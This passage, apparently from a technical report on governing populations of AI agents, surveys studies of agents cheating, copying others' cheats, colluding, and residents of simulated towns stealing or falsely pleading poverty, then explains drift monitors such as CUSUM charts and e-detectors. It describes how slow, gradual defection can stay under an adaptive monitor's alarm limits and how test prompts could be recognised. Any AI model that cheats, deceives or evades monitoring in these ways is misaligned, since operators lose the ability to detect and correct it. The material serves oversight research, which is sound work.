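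To estimate roughly how this could affect the 90/10 mix, suppose ten agents, nine on Astra and one on Grok, attempt a task one after another, and each can read all earlier submissions. Each agent cheats at its Gray Swan rate until a cheat appears in the record, after which each later agent has a 94% probability of cheating.

| Team | Expected share of agents that cheat |
|---|---|
| Nine Astra and one Grok, working separately | 5.8% |
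| Ten Astra, sharing a record | 4.1% |
| Nine Astra and one Grok, sharing a record, Grok last | 8.7% |
| Nine Astra and one Grok, sharing a record, Grok first | 50% |

The same ten agents produce rates of 9% or 50% depending on who goes first, so the rate can't be predicted from the share of each model alone. The calculation is probably too pessimistic about Astra, because a model that rarely cheats may also be slower to copy cheating. The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated far more often than Astra even before they had seen another agent do it. Confirming whether Astra is slower to copy would require an experiment with both models in the same team.

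Other results are more encouraging for a designer who has only solo tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three models ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year, first alone and then in competition at one location. GPT-6 Sol, whose lead was the biggest gap in the ranking, came first in both settings and won three of the four competitive games. Its average balance still fell by 27% under competition, from \$14,428 to \$10,530, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell by only 12%. Grok 4.7 was \$1,302 ahead of Opus when each ran alone and \$164 behind when they competed.

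### Rules that select their own population

A governance rule can itself be a cause of turnover. If the rule makes an agent of type $i$ leave with probability $x_i$ in each period, and nobody new arrives, the shares in the next period are

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,(1-x_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,(1-x_j)}$$

An expulsion rule might remove 30% of the Grok agents and 1% of the Astra agents each week from the 70/30 mix of Astra and Grok. If each model keeps cheating at the rate measured in testing, then after four weeks Grok's share falls to just under 10% and the overall cheating rate falls from 15.8% to 5.6%. No agent has changed its behaviour, but the operator might wrongly conclude that the threat of expulsion deters cheating. The improvement would disappear if the operator reopened registration to the old pool of applicants, whereas a deterrent would also work on newcomers.

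Selection also changes which setting is best. In the earlier threshold example, the best threshold rises as the share of harmful agents falls, so a rule that permanently removed harmful agents would make its own threshold too strict. The designer could anticipate this by simulating expulsions over a longer period. SWARM's sweeps could not have shown this because no agent left permanently.

A rule can also drive out the wrong agents. SWARM's staking rule requires agents to put down a deposit, which its documentation describes as filtering out agents with too little capital. That helps only if poor agents are also the harmful ones. Suppose honest agents earn 1 per task and agents that cut corners earn 1.5. A fee of 1.2 per task will make all the honest agents leave while the others stay. Economists call this adverse selection. SWARM checks for a similar pattern in individual interactions using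 the quality gap, the average soft label of accepted interactions minus that of rejected ones. A negative gap means the system is accepting the worse interactions.

Even removing the right agents may come too late. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had seen only an empty record. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. An operator who expels the first cheater therefore leaves behind every agent that saw the cheat. The equation for $w_i'$ assumes that types are fixed, so it would not capture the effect of seeing a cheat.

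### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of populations under identical rules. It ran five versions of the ten-resident simulated town mentioned earlier, each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth had three residents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on GPT-5-mini and two on Claude. Every town had the same map, jobs, starting resources and written prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Residents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. They could propose new rules, which passed with 70% approval.

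| Town | Alive after 15 days | Violations per 100 actions | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | Moderate number, between 55% and 85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 4.6 | Few proposals, mostly in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4 | Most active of the five, close to 55% in favour |

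Violations here are thefts, arson and physical attacks. The mixed town's rate is its 237 violations divided by the number of actions, which is inferred from the published rates for each model.

The 70% pass mark had different effects in different towns. If ten residents vote independently and each approves with a probability of 98%, practically every proposal will pass. If the probability is 55%, only about 27% will. A designer who tested the pass mark in the Claude town would have found that it never blocked a proposal.

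Survival and lawfulness did not go together. The Gemini town had the highest violation rate but lost nobody, and the GPT-5-mini town died out because its residents failed to coordinate. The violation count also missed deception about money. Akkil and colleagues checked residents' statements against their account balances and found 18 cases in the Claude town where a resident pleaded poverty while holding unspent credits. No other town had as many, although the Claude residents never stole, attacked anyone or set anything on fire.

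The mixed town tests whether violations in a mixed population can be predicted by adding up the models' separate rates. If each model had violated the rules as often per action as it did in its own town, the mixed town would have had roughly 390 violations, but it had 237. Most of the difference came from Grok, whose rate fell from 4.6% to 0.4%. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, GPT-5-mini's barely changed, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it.

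The other agents' norms are only one possible reason for the Grok result. Grok's rate in its own town covers less than four days in which everyone was dying, and desperate agents may steal more. Claude's increase consists of three violations, all by one resident, in more than 8,000 actions. Claude's confirmed deception fell. Ten Claude residents committed 18 verified frauds in their own town. At that rate, the two in the mixed town would have committed three or four, but the audit confirmed none.

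Violation rates also varied widely among residents that ran on the same model. Two of the three Gemini residents in the mixed town committed 216 of the 237 violations, at rates of 7.8% and 3.1%, while the third's rate was 0.6%. An agent's model therefore predicts its violation rate less well than the averages suggest, and a mixture formula based on models would be unreliable for a group this small.

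The violation count in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the residents had begun to restrain one another. Selection is another possible explanation. Seven of the ten residents died, and if the violent ones died early, violations would level off even if no survivor had changed. The most violent resident was probably not active for the whole period, because the published rates imply that it took about 1,500 actions, compared with roughly 4,000 for each Claude resident.

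The published figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs gave the same overall picture with different numbers, and they do not claim to rank the models. They chose fast, inexpensive models, which their developers have since superseded. The finding that the same written rules can work in one population and fail in another carries over to newer models, but the rates for particular models do not.

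### When the best structure depends on the model

Emergence World kept the rules fixed and compared populations, while *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) varied both. The study organised teams of AI agents after seven historical forms of government and ran each structure with three language models on two sets of tasks. PinchBench has 23 short tasks, such as drafting an email or managing a calendar, and ClaweBench has 104 longer ones. In the structure named after China's Tang dynasty, a planner drafts a proposal, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. In the Qin-Han structure, work passes down a chain of specialists who cannot send it back.

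The best structures and their scores were as follows.

| | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | Tang, 88.2% | Mongol, 67.3% | Edo, 87.7% |
| ClaweBench | Qin-Han, 49.8% | Soviet, 55.5% | Qin-Han, 25.4% |

A designer who tested the seven structures on short tasks with MiniMax would choose Tang. If Gemini then replaced MiniMax, Tang's score would drop to 27.2%, the lowest of the seven, while the Edo structure would score 87.7%. With Kimi, Tang would score 21.6% and the Mongol structure 67.3%. Keeping Tang would therefore mean a score about 61 percentage points lower than Edo's with Gemini, or 46 points lower than Mongol's with Kimi.

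Fei and colleagues traced the failure with Kimi to the reviewer, which rejected proposals up to 15 times in a row. In 18 of the 23 tasks, the team used up its 32 steps without getting approval. A review stage improved the results when the model could satisfy the reviewer, but otherwise the team used up all its steps. Repeated rejection does not explain the low score of Gemini's Tang teams, and the cause is unclear. They took 5.6 steps on average, slightly fewer than MiniMax's 5.9, so they were not stuck in a loop of revisions.

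On ClaweBench, the gap between the best and worst structure ranged from 8 to 12 points across models, compared with 57 to 61 on PinchBench. Each combination had only one full run, and with 104 tasks the standard error of a ClaweBench score can be as large as five points, so the Soviet structure's half-point lead over Qin-Han with Kimi is too small to be meaningful. The standard error on PinchBench can reach ten points, but a 61-point gap is much larger than that.

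These structures divide up work and don't suspend or tax agents, so the results apply to governance rules only by analogy. Because all the agents in a team ran on the same model, the experiment shows what can happen when a provider switches every agent to a new model at once, but not what would happen if the agents were replaced gradually.

### Tipping points

A population can change gradually with little effect until replacing one more agent transforms it. SWARM's project page reports such a transition in a study of 11 scenarios. Systems collapsed when adversarial agents made up somewhere between 37.5% and 50% of the population, and adjusting the governance rules delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

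In a group of eight, those percentages correspond to three and four agents, and the eight-agent scenario described earlier in which all activity stopped had four adversaries. If the other scenarios near the transition were about the same size, the systems that survived differed from those that collapsed by a single replaced agent. It would then be unsafe to assume that a market with a thousand agents can tolerate 370 adversaries, because results from groups of eight cannot show whether the share of adversaries or their number matters.

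Epidemiology offers one explanation for sudden transitions. In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins applies to AI agents the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of others that one infected individual infects when everyone is susceptible. He also derives thresholds of population size, network density and communication bandwidth above which collusion sustains itself. Suppose the basic reproduction number for corruption is 2. If 60% of agents resist corruption, each corrupted agent initially corrupts an average of 0.8 others, and outbreaks die out. If turnover lowers the resistant share to 40%, that average rises to 1.2, and the standard formula for a large, randomly mixing population predicts that a major outbreak will reach about 31% of susceptible agents. Calibration runs with the original mix would have contained only small outbreaks, so they would not have shown how close the system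 was to a large one.

A small group of committed agents, which never change their behaviour, can also overturn a convention. In the naming experiments by Ashery and colleagues (2025) described earlier, the share of committed agents needed to do this varied widely between language models. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* examines the same process with much simpler agents. Ordinary agents have fixed positions in a network and adopt whichever of two behaviours has been more common among their neighbours. Committed agents always show the new behaviour.

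Committed agents who stay where they are need to make up about 25% of the population to win over the majority. If they move even occasionally, by swapping places with a neighbour, about a tenth of that share is enough. Population size made almost no difference between 100 and 1,600 agents. The old convention was harder to dislodge when agents had longer memories. Longer simulations made it easier to dislodge, because in most settings the committed minority always won eventually. According to the fitted formula, doubling the size of the minority cuts the time it needs to win to about a third.

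A convention that holds throughout a simulation may still be in decline, so a designer who calibrates on runs of 200 steps could find a safe share of stubborn agents that is not safe over 5,000. But the minority's eventual victory depends on the strong assumptions that the committed agents never change, no one can expel them, and ordinary agents have no preference between the two behaviours. A live system with a working suspension rule is not certain to satisfy any of these.

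### When norms outlast their members

Early experiments with language models suggested that newcomers threaten cooperation. In GovSim (2024), Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents manage a shared resource such as a fishery. Once a group had learned to fish sustainably, they added a newcomer whose only goal was to maximise its own catch, and the groups fared worse. The models are long out of date, and a newcomer told to be greedy is a severe test of cooperation.

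Newcomers that copy their neighbours have the opposite effect. Suppose the convention-tipping model has no committed agents, and every agent has four neighbours and follows the old convention. If the operator replaces one agent with an ordinary newcomer that starts with the new behaviour, the newcomer sees four neighbours following the old convention and switches at the next step. Each neighbour sees only one nonconforming agent out of four, so it doesn't change. The operator could replace every agent this way, one at a time, and the convention would survive without any of its original followers. If the operator replaced half of the agents at once, the two behaviours would start about equally common and either could prevail. The speed of turnover can therefore matter more than the total amount.

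Jacobs and Campbell showed something similar with people in 1961. Participants sat in a dark room and estimated how far a point of light moved, though it was stationary. Actors in the first groups gave greatly exaggerated estimates, and the experimenters then replaced the members one by one. The exaggeration persisted for several generations of participants after the last actor left, but it shrank with each one until newcomers gave the estimates they would have given without the actors' influence. A norm sustained only by imitation may survive turnover for a while and still fade.

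Written records can preserve a norm even if old and new members never overlap. The survivors in Emergence World's mixed town seem to have had this in mind when they passed a protocol for welcoming a new resident and a law to restore the town's founding history. Two residents also published a letter to the newcomer. The new resident never appeared, so nobody knows whether it would have followed their rules. In Vaid's experiments, agents did learn from a record left by others, but they learned to cheat. An operator who clears the shared record when a cheater leaves may stop a bad habit from spreading to newcomers, but may also delete what the good agents had written.

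An institution can also persist as a pattern while its members come and go. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran simulations with 30 language-model agents that could join a leader, leave, or start their own group. Groups grew, leaders exploited their members, members left, and new groups formed, yet the agents kept returning to an arrangement with several competing leaders. A rule that depended only on there being several groups, such as a cap on group size, might stay well calibrated throughout, whereas a rule based on a particular leader's record would be out of date as soon as the members left.

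## Detecting drift and interpreting an alarm

When an agent keeps its name but runs on a new model, the operator's register does not change, so the operator can detect the switch only from data on the agent's behaviour. A monitor compares new observations with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. An alarm is evidence that something changed, but the operator needs other methods to find out who or what changed and whether the change does any harm.

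### What an operator can monitor

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes recording each interaction with a deployed language model as a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, then reducing the record to a score that a monitor can track over time. For a population of agents, the operator can compute such scores from the agents' actions, who they interact with, the outcomes, and the model each agent runs on.

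These records reveal different changes. SWARM's language-model agents made about eight times as many proposals as the scripted ones for nearly the same payoffs, so the difference would have shown up in a count of actions but not in a chart of payoffs. Pairings can change even if each agent is as active as before. If colluders make up 10% of a population, they would meet each other in only 1% of random pairings, but in up to 10% of interactions if they sought each other out, without anyone trading more often. Outcomes are closest to what the operator cares about, but they tend to be available late and measured through a proxy such as the toxicity score. A test of model identity can detect a change of model before it affects any outcome.

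Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, add the agent's written reasoning to the list of things to monitor. They imagine an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts to do so for different reasons, which someone could exploit. Monitoring the approval rate would not detect this change. They point out that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so they treat a shift in the reasoning as grounds for a review, not as proof of a problem.

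### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Suppose auditors found 10 harmful interactions among 200 last month and 20 among 200 this month. In a permutation test, the operator pools the 400 results, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of 200 and records the difference in the number of harmful interactions, then repeats this thousands of times. About 9% of shuffles give a difference of ten or more, so the apparent doubling could easily be luck. With 1,000 interactions a month and the same rates, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would give a difference as large as the observed one.

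Comparing texts is harder because two samples of text may have no sentence in common. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure known as the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are old responses, $y$ and $y'$ are new ones, and $k$ measures how similar two responses are. If nothing has changed, old responses are as similar to new ones as to each other, and the terms cancel. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions where two responses have the same token (a word or fragment of a word). With ten samples per prompt, the test caught a typical modification, such as compressing or watermarking the model, 77% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision, which barely changes this measure of similarity.

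A test can also go wrong if its alarm level is set using samples of different sizes from those it will compare. In one of Narayanan and Nagaraj's settings, the baseline has 500 records of an agent's reasoning, and the monitor compares it with the latest 100. A common shortcut is to set the alarm level by splitting the 500 into two halves and measuring how much they differ. With their distance measure, the difference expected by chance is proportional to $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$, which is 0.008 for two halves of 250 but 0.012 for samples of 500 and 100. The shortcut therefore sets the alarm level too low. In their simulation on synthetic data, it flagged roughly 90% of normal agents when the target was 5%. Setting the level with samples of 500 and 100 removed the problem.

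Even a well-calibrated test gives too many false alarms if the operator keeps repeating it. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run weekly on fresh data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

### CUSUM step by step

Sequential methods treat monitoring as one continuing procedure with its own false-alarm rate. The oldest is Shewhart's control chart, which raises an alarm when a single observation falls outside fixed limits, commonly three standard deviations either side of the mean. With these limits and normally distributed data, it gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the chart takes about 44 observations on average to detect it. Halme and Koivunen explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) that the chart is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest observation.

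CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence instead. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Let $f_0$ be the baseline distribution of the score and $f_1$ its distribution after the change that the operator wants to catch. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the monitor updates

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. The logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when an observation is more likely after the change than before it. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

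Suppose the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator wants to detect a rise in the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then $x_t - 0.5$.

| Observation | Score $x_t$ | $x_t - 0.5$ | Total $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The choice of $h$ sets the false-alarm rate. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound of $e^h$ observations on the average time to an alarm when there is no change. An $h$ of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, is therefore enough for an average of at least 1,000 observations.

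The detection delay depends on $h$ and on how much evidence each observation provides. If $\gamma$ is the average time to a false alarm, then

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) states this formula for the limit in which false alarms become very rare, so it is an approximation at $\gamma = 1{,}000$. In the same limit, no other method with the same false-alarm rate can be faster. For a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations in normal data, $D$ equals $\mu^2/2$.

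| Shift in standard deviations | Delay if $\gamma$ = 1,000 | Delay if $\gamma$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 74 |
| 0.2 | 345 | 461 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a third to the delay in detecting a shift, whereas halving the size of the shift quadruples it. An operator can therefore set a strict limit on false alarms, but small shifts will go unnoticed for a long time.

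These delays assume that the operator guessed the size of the shift correctly. If the chart is designed for a shift of 1 and the true shift is 0.2, the total falls by an average of 0.3 per observation and keeps returning to zero. A chart designed for a shift of 0.2 still works when the true shift is 1, but takes about 38 observations instead of 14. It is therefore safer to design for the smallest shift that matters.

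If 100 agents each have a separate chart, and each chart gives a false alarm every 1,000 observations, the charts together give one about every ten rounds. The operator can reduce this to one in 1,000 rounds by raising $h$ from 6.9 to about 11.5, but detecting a one-standard-deviation shift then takes 23 observations per agent instead of 14.

### When observations depend on one another

The formulas above assume that observations are independent, but observations from interacting agents are not. In Vaid's experiments, seeing one accepted cheat made agents far more likely to cheat. An agent's reputation affects who will deal with it next, and learning agents can go through long cycles. Xie makes the same point about language models in general, noting that users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops.

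If high scores tend to follow high scores, the CUSUM total can climb to the limit even when nothing has changed. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, scores two steps apart 0.25, and so on. The variance of a long sum is then three times as large as for independent scores. The average time to a false alarm falls from about 2,000 observations to about 40 at the same $h$ of 6.9, according to a rough calculation that treats the total as a continuous random walk.

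One remedy, which Xie suggests, is to compare each score with what the recent history would predict, and so test for a change in the distribution of the next score given the past. The operator then needs a model of normal dependence, such as how far an incident of cheating usually spreads, and anything the model leaves out may still look like drift.

### Alarms that are valid at any stopping time

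Another approach is to use anytime-valid methods, which assume less about the baseline. Their guarantees hold at every stopping time, which is a moment that an observer chooses using only the data so far, such as "when the third complaint arrives". An operator can therefore check the results continuously.

For change detection, the main tool is the e-detector, which *E-detectors* (2022) introduced. One way to picture it is as a group of gamblers. A new gambler arrives before each observation with one unit of money and bets that the baseline is wrong. The odds are such that no gambler can expect to gain while the baseline holds. The e-detector $M_t$ is the total money after $t$ observations. Since $t$ gamblers have brought one unit each, the expected total is at most $t$, and the same holds at any stopping time $\tau$:

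$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches $A$, then $M_\tau$ is at least $A$ at the alarm, so the expected time to a false alarm is at least $A$. This argument does not require a normal distribution.

Suppose harm normally occurs in at most 5% of interactions. A gambler's money could be multiplied by 2.9 after a harmful interaction and by 0.9 after a harmless one, which averages to 1 when the rate is 5%. If harm rises to 20%, the money grows by about 14% per interaction and takes roughly 54 interactions to trigger an alarm set at 1,000 times the starting amount. The baseline only requires that the chance of harm in the next interaction never exceeds 5%, given everything that has happened so far. The interactions need not be independent or follow any particular distribution.

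For interacting agents, even this condition can be too strong. If cheating normally spreads for a while after each incident, the chance of harm sometimes exceeds 5% in a system that has not changed. The operator must then raise the limit or set the odds according to recent events. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a proven average time to false alarm for many problems of this kind, but this guarantee does not cover how quickly they detect a change.

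The average wait before a false alarm can also mislead. A rule that raises an alarm immediately half of the time, and otherwise waits about 2,000 observations, has an average wait of 1,000 but is useless. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore also limits the chance of a false alarm by fixed times. The e-detector in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) already meets such a limit, since its chance of a false alarm within $m$ observations is at most $m/A$. With $A = 1{,}000$, that is at most 10% in the first 100 observations. According to *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026), e-detectors can represent every alarm rule that meets a stronger version of this condition, in which the observer may choose $m$ as the data arrive.

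Operators who cannot tolerate repeated false alarms can limit the chance of ever having one. To do this, they give later gamblers less starting money, so that the total across all gamblers never exceeds one unit. With a 5% limit and the weights that *Non-partitioned e-detectors* recommends, a shift of one standard deviation that follows 10,000 quiet observations takes about 35 observations to detect.

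### Has the model behind an agent changed?

Developers usually access a language model through another company's interface, and that company may change the model without notice. To detect such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some interfaces also return the model's log probabilities for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests and uses a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods.

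The method could detect a single step of further training. At 2025 prices, hourly checks would cost about \$0.14 a year, compared with \$146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 interfaces for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per interface per year. They had no independent record to check these against. Two of the providers they contacted said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

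Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the interfaces they could reach return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents their method for detecting model changes through the rest. At the lowest temperature setting, a model should always choose its most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, the reply varies, and a tiny change to the model is enough to break the tie. The method searches for such prompts and later checks whether their replies still vary.

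The researchers sent each of five such prompts three times. If two tokens are equally likely, the three replies to one prompt will agree by chance 25% of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 interfaces showed a lasting change. One of these changes matched a public notice that the provider had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

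Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware or software that slightly alters the same model's output. Both are so sensitive that many of the changes they find may have no effect on how an agent trades or shares resources. They also require access that a marketplace operator may not have, since the agents' developers usually hold the accounts with the model providers. And a provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model.

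Fingerprinting instead identifies which known model an interface most resembles. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined it with Gao and colleagues' test to check resellers that claimed to offer well-known models. The two methods broadly agreed, but each supplied evidence that the other did not. A reseller that passes Gao and colleagues' test may still not provide the genuine model, because passing shows only that no difference appeared on the prompts used.

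An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same, because it has new instructions, new tools or a longer memory. Detecting such changes requires testing the agent itself.

### Tests for whole populations of agents

Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask every agent the same questions at several times. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the lists for each agent, question and time. It uses these averages to measure the distance between every two points, where a point is one agent at one time, and places the points on a low-dimensional map that preserves the distances as well as possible. Bridgeford and Helm call this map the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space. An agent that has not changed should stay near the same place on the map.

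To decide whether an agent has moved by more than chance would explain, the test shuffles the agent's answers between the two dates and recalculates its movement. A second test checks for movement in a group by swapping the two dates for randomly chosen members. The group test takes much less computation and, in simulations, usually kept false alarms near the intended 5%. The single-agent test had a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10%.

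The main demonstration used 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All ran on the same small model, and each drew on the tweets of one politician up to a given date. Bridgeford and Helm questioned them at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024 on public health, on politics in general, and on candy and chocolate. The candy questions were a control, because a change in those answers would point to general drift rather than a shift in political views.

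The agents changed on all three topics. On public health, the largest changes clustered around the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker for general politics (0.34, p = 0.11) and absent for candy (0.01). This supports the method, since the pandemic gave politicians a reason to discuss health differently. But one event and 13 intervals are too few to show that the correlation was really higher for health than for politics. The agents did not interact with each other, although the politicians did.

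The test cannot identify which part of an agent changed. In this case, the source of the change is known because the model stayed constant by design and only the tweets varied. The operator of a live system would need separate evidence.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve components into one Agent Stability Index. The components fall into four weighted groups: consistency of responses (0.30), use of tools (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25) and limits on behaviour (0.20). Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the monitor raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

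Rath reports that drift cut task success from 87% to 51%. All the results come from 847 simulated workflows that model how GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models behave, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not measurements of real agents. The index's weights are also a weakness. If coordination collapsed completely and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not low enough for an alarm. The rate of human intervention, which Rath calls the ultimate indicator of drift, has a weight of only about 0.07.

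### Fixed and adaptive baselines

Bridgeford and Helm's tests detect any change, but agents that learn are supposed to change. One solution is to let the baseline move with them. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) examines what an operator gains and loses by doing so.

One way to detect drift is to summarise the whole population's position on the map of agents as a single number at each step and plot it on a Shewhart chart. The chart raises an alarm when the number is more than $k$ standard deviations from the baseline average. The baseline can be a fixed early period or an adaptive window of the most recent $w$ steps, which moves forward with each new observation.

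If a system drifts steadily by 0.005 standard deviations per step, after 1,000 steps it will be five standard deviations from where it began, and a fixed chart with limits at three will signal at almost every step. The average of a 200-step adaptive baseline lags only about 100 steps behind, so the newest observation looks half a standard deviation too high, and the chance of an alarm at each step rises from about 0.3% to 0.5%. These numbers are the same whether the drift comes from useful learning or from an agent that is gradually misleading the others.

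#### What they simulated

The first simulations had five agents running on GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model. Each agent had a memory of questions and answers and learned by asking the others. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed occasionally. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. Agents that updated their memories did much better, so an operator would want agents that change.

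A chart with a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300 gave repeated false alarms as these agents learned, while one with an adaptive baseline of 200 steps gave few. Helm and colleagues then had one agent start giving a false answer at step 400. When the agent switched within 10 steps, the adaptive chart signalled clearly. When the agent took 800 steps to reach the same rate of false answers, the chart's limits moved with the system, and the monitored number mostly stayed within them. The gradual change also did more lasting damage, because the other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden switch but settled at a lower level after the gradual one.

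For larger experiments, a simple program that imitates how such agents pass on answers replaced the language model. In 100 repetitions, a slow defection was nearly indistinguishable from no defection when the chart's limits were five standard deviations wide. In one system of 100,000 agents, 100 defectors spread a false answer to 57% of the others, and the chart signalled less often than in matching runs without defectors.

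Defection was sometimes detectable. With a smaller set of questions, a single defector reached every other agent, but in systems of 1,000 agents or more it also made alarms 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent. Helm and colleagues established this increase by pooling 30 pairs of runs. An operator with one system and no matching run for comparison would find the increase much harder to detect.

#### What they prove

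They prove that an adaptive chart can detect a sudden, permanent shift only while the baseline still includes observations from before it. If the shift has size $\delta$ and began $j$ steps ago, the remaining difference is roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{j}{w}\right)\delta$$

which reaches zero after $w$ steps. From then on, the chance of an alarm is the ordinary false-alarm rate, however large the shift was.

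Helm and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently slow defection can move the system by a given amount while the chance of an alarm stays arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. The amount has an upper limit, and the result requires enough defecting agents. One condition is that the effect on the system is proportional to the number of false answers, which they assume rather than derive from how agents behave. They also assume that, without defection, the monitored number is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. They acknowledge that their own simulations violate this assumption, which also fits poorly with a method meant to follow changing systems.

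A fixed baseline has the opposite problem, because it can raise an alarm over legitimate learning. If that learning moves the average by more than $k$ standard deviations, the chance of an alarm provably approaches one as the baseline period gets longer.

CUSUM still involves a trade-off between missing slow drift and raising false alarms. If the baseline adapts, it absorbs a slow change and the chart misses it. If the baseline is fixed, the effects of legitimate learning accumulate until they trigger an alarm. Helm and colleagues suggest that running the two kinds of chart together may still make evasion harder.

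#### What they conjecture

They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every adversary. This is plausible for monitors that only compare current behaviour with past behaviour. If learning and defection produced identical data, no statistical test could distinguish them.

Checking agents' behaviour against the truth gives an operator more information. Forty of the questions in the simulation had answers that never changed, so a decline in accuracy on them could not be a response to a changing world. An operator who knew some of those answers could detect the decline by checking the agents' answers against them, without treating everything the agents learned as suspicious. This works only if the operator can answer the questions and the agents do not recognise them as a test.

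### What an alarm leaves open

Suppose a CUSUM chart signals that harm has become more common. The existing agents may have adapted to the rule, or different agents may have arrived. The environment may have changed, such as through a shortage that makes every trade riskier. Or the measurement may be wrong, for example because someone updated the software that scores interactions. Each cause requires a different response, so the operator needs to identify it before changing the rule.

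The most useful first step is to follow a fixed cohort, meaning the agents that were present both before and after the change. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the cohort's rates of harm in the two periods. Let $L_0$ be the earlier rate among agents that have since left, who made up a share $x$ of the old population, and $N_1$ the later rate among newcomers, who make up a share $n$ of the new one. If all agents are equally active, the change in the overall rate is exactly

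$$M_1 - M_0 = (S_1 - S_0) + n\,(N_1 - S_1) - x\,(L_0 - S_0)$$

Suppose the cohort's harm rate rose from 5% to 6%, the 30% of agents who left had a rate of 2%, and the 30% who replaced them had a rate of 15%. The overall harm rate then rose from 4.1% to 8.7%. Of this 4.6-percentage-point increase, the cohort's own change accounts for 1.0, the newcomers' higher rate for 2.7, and the loss of unusually safe agents for 0.9.

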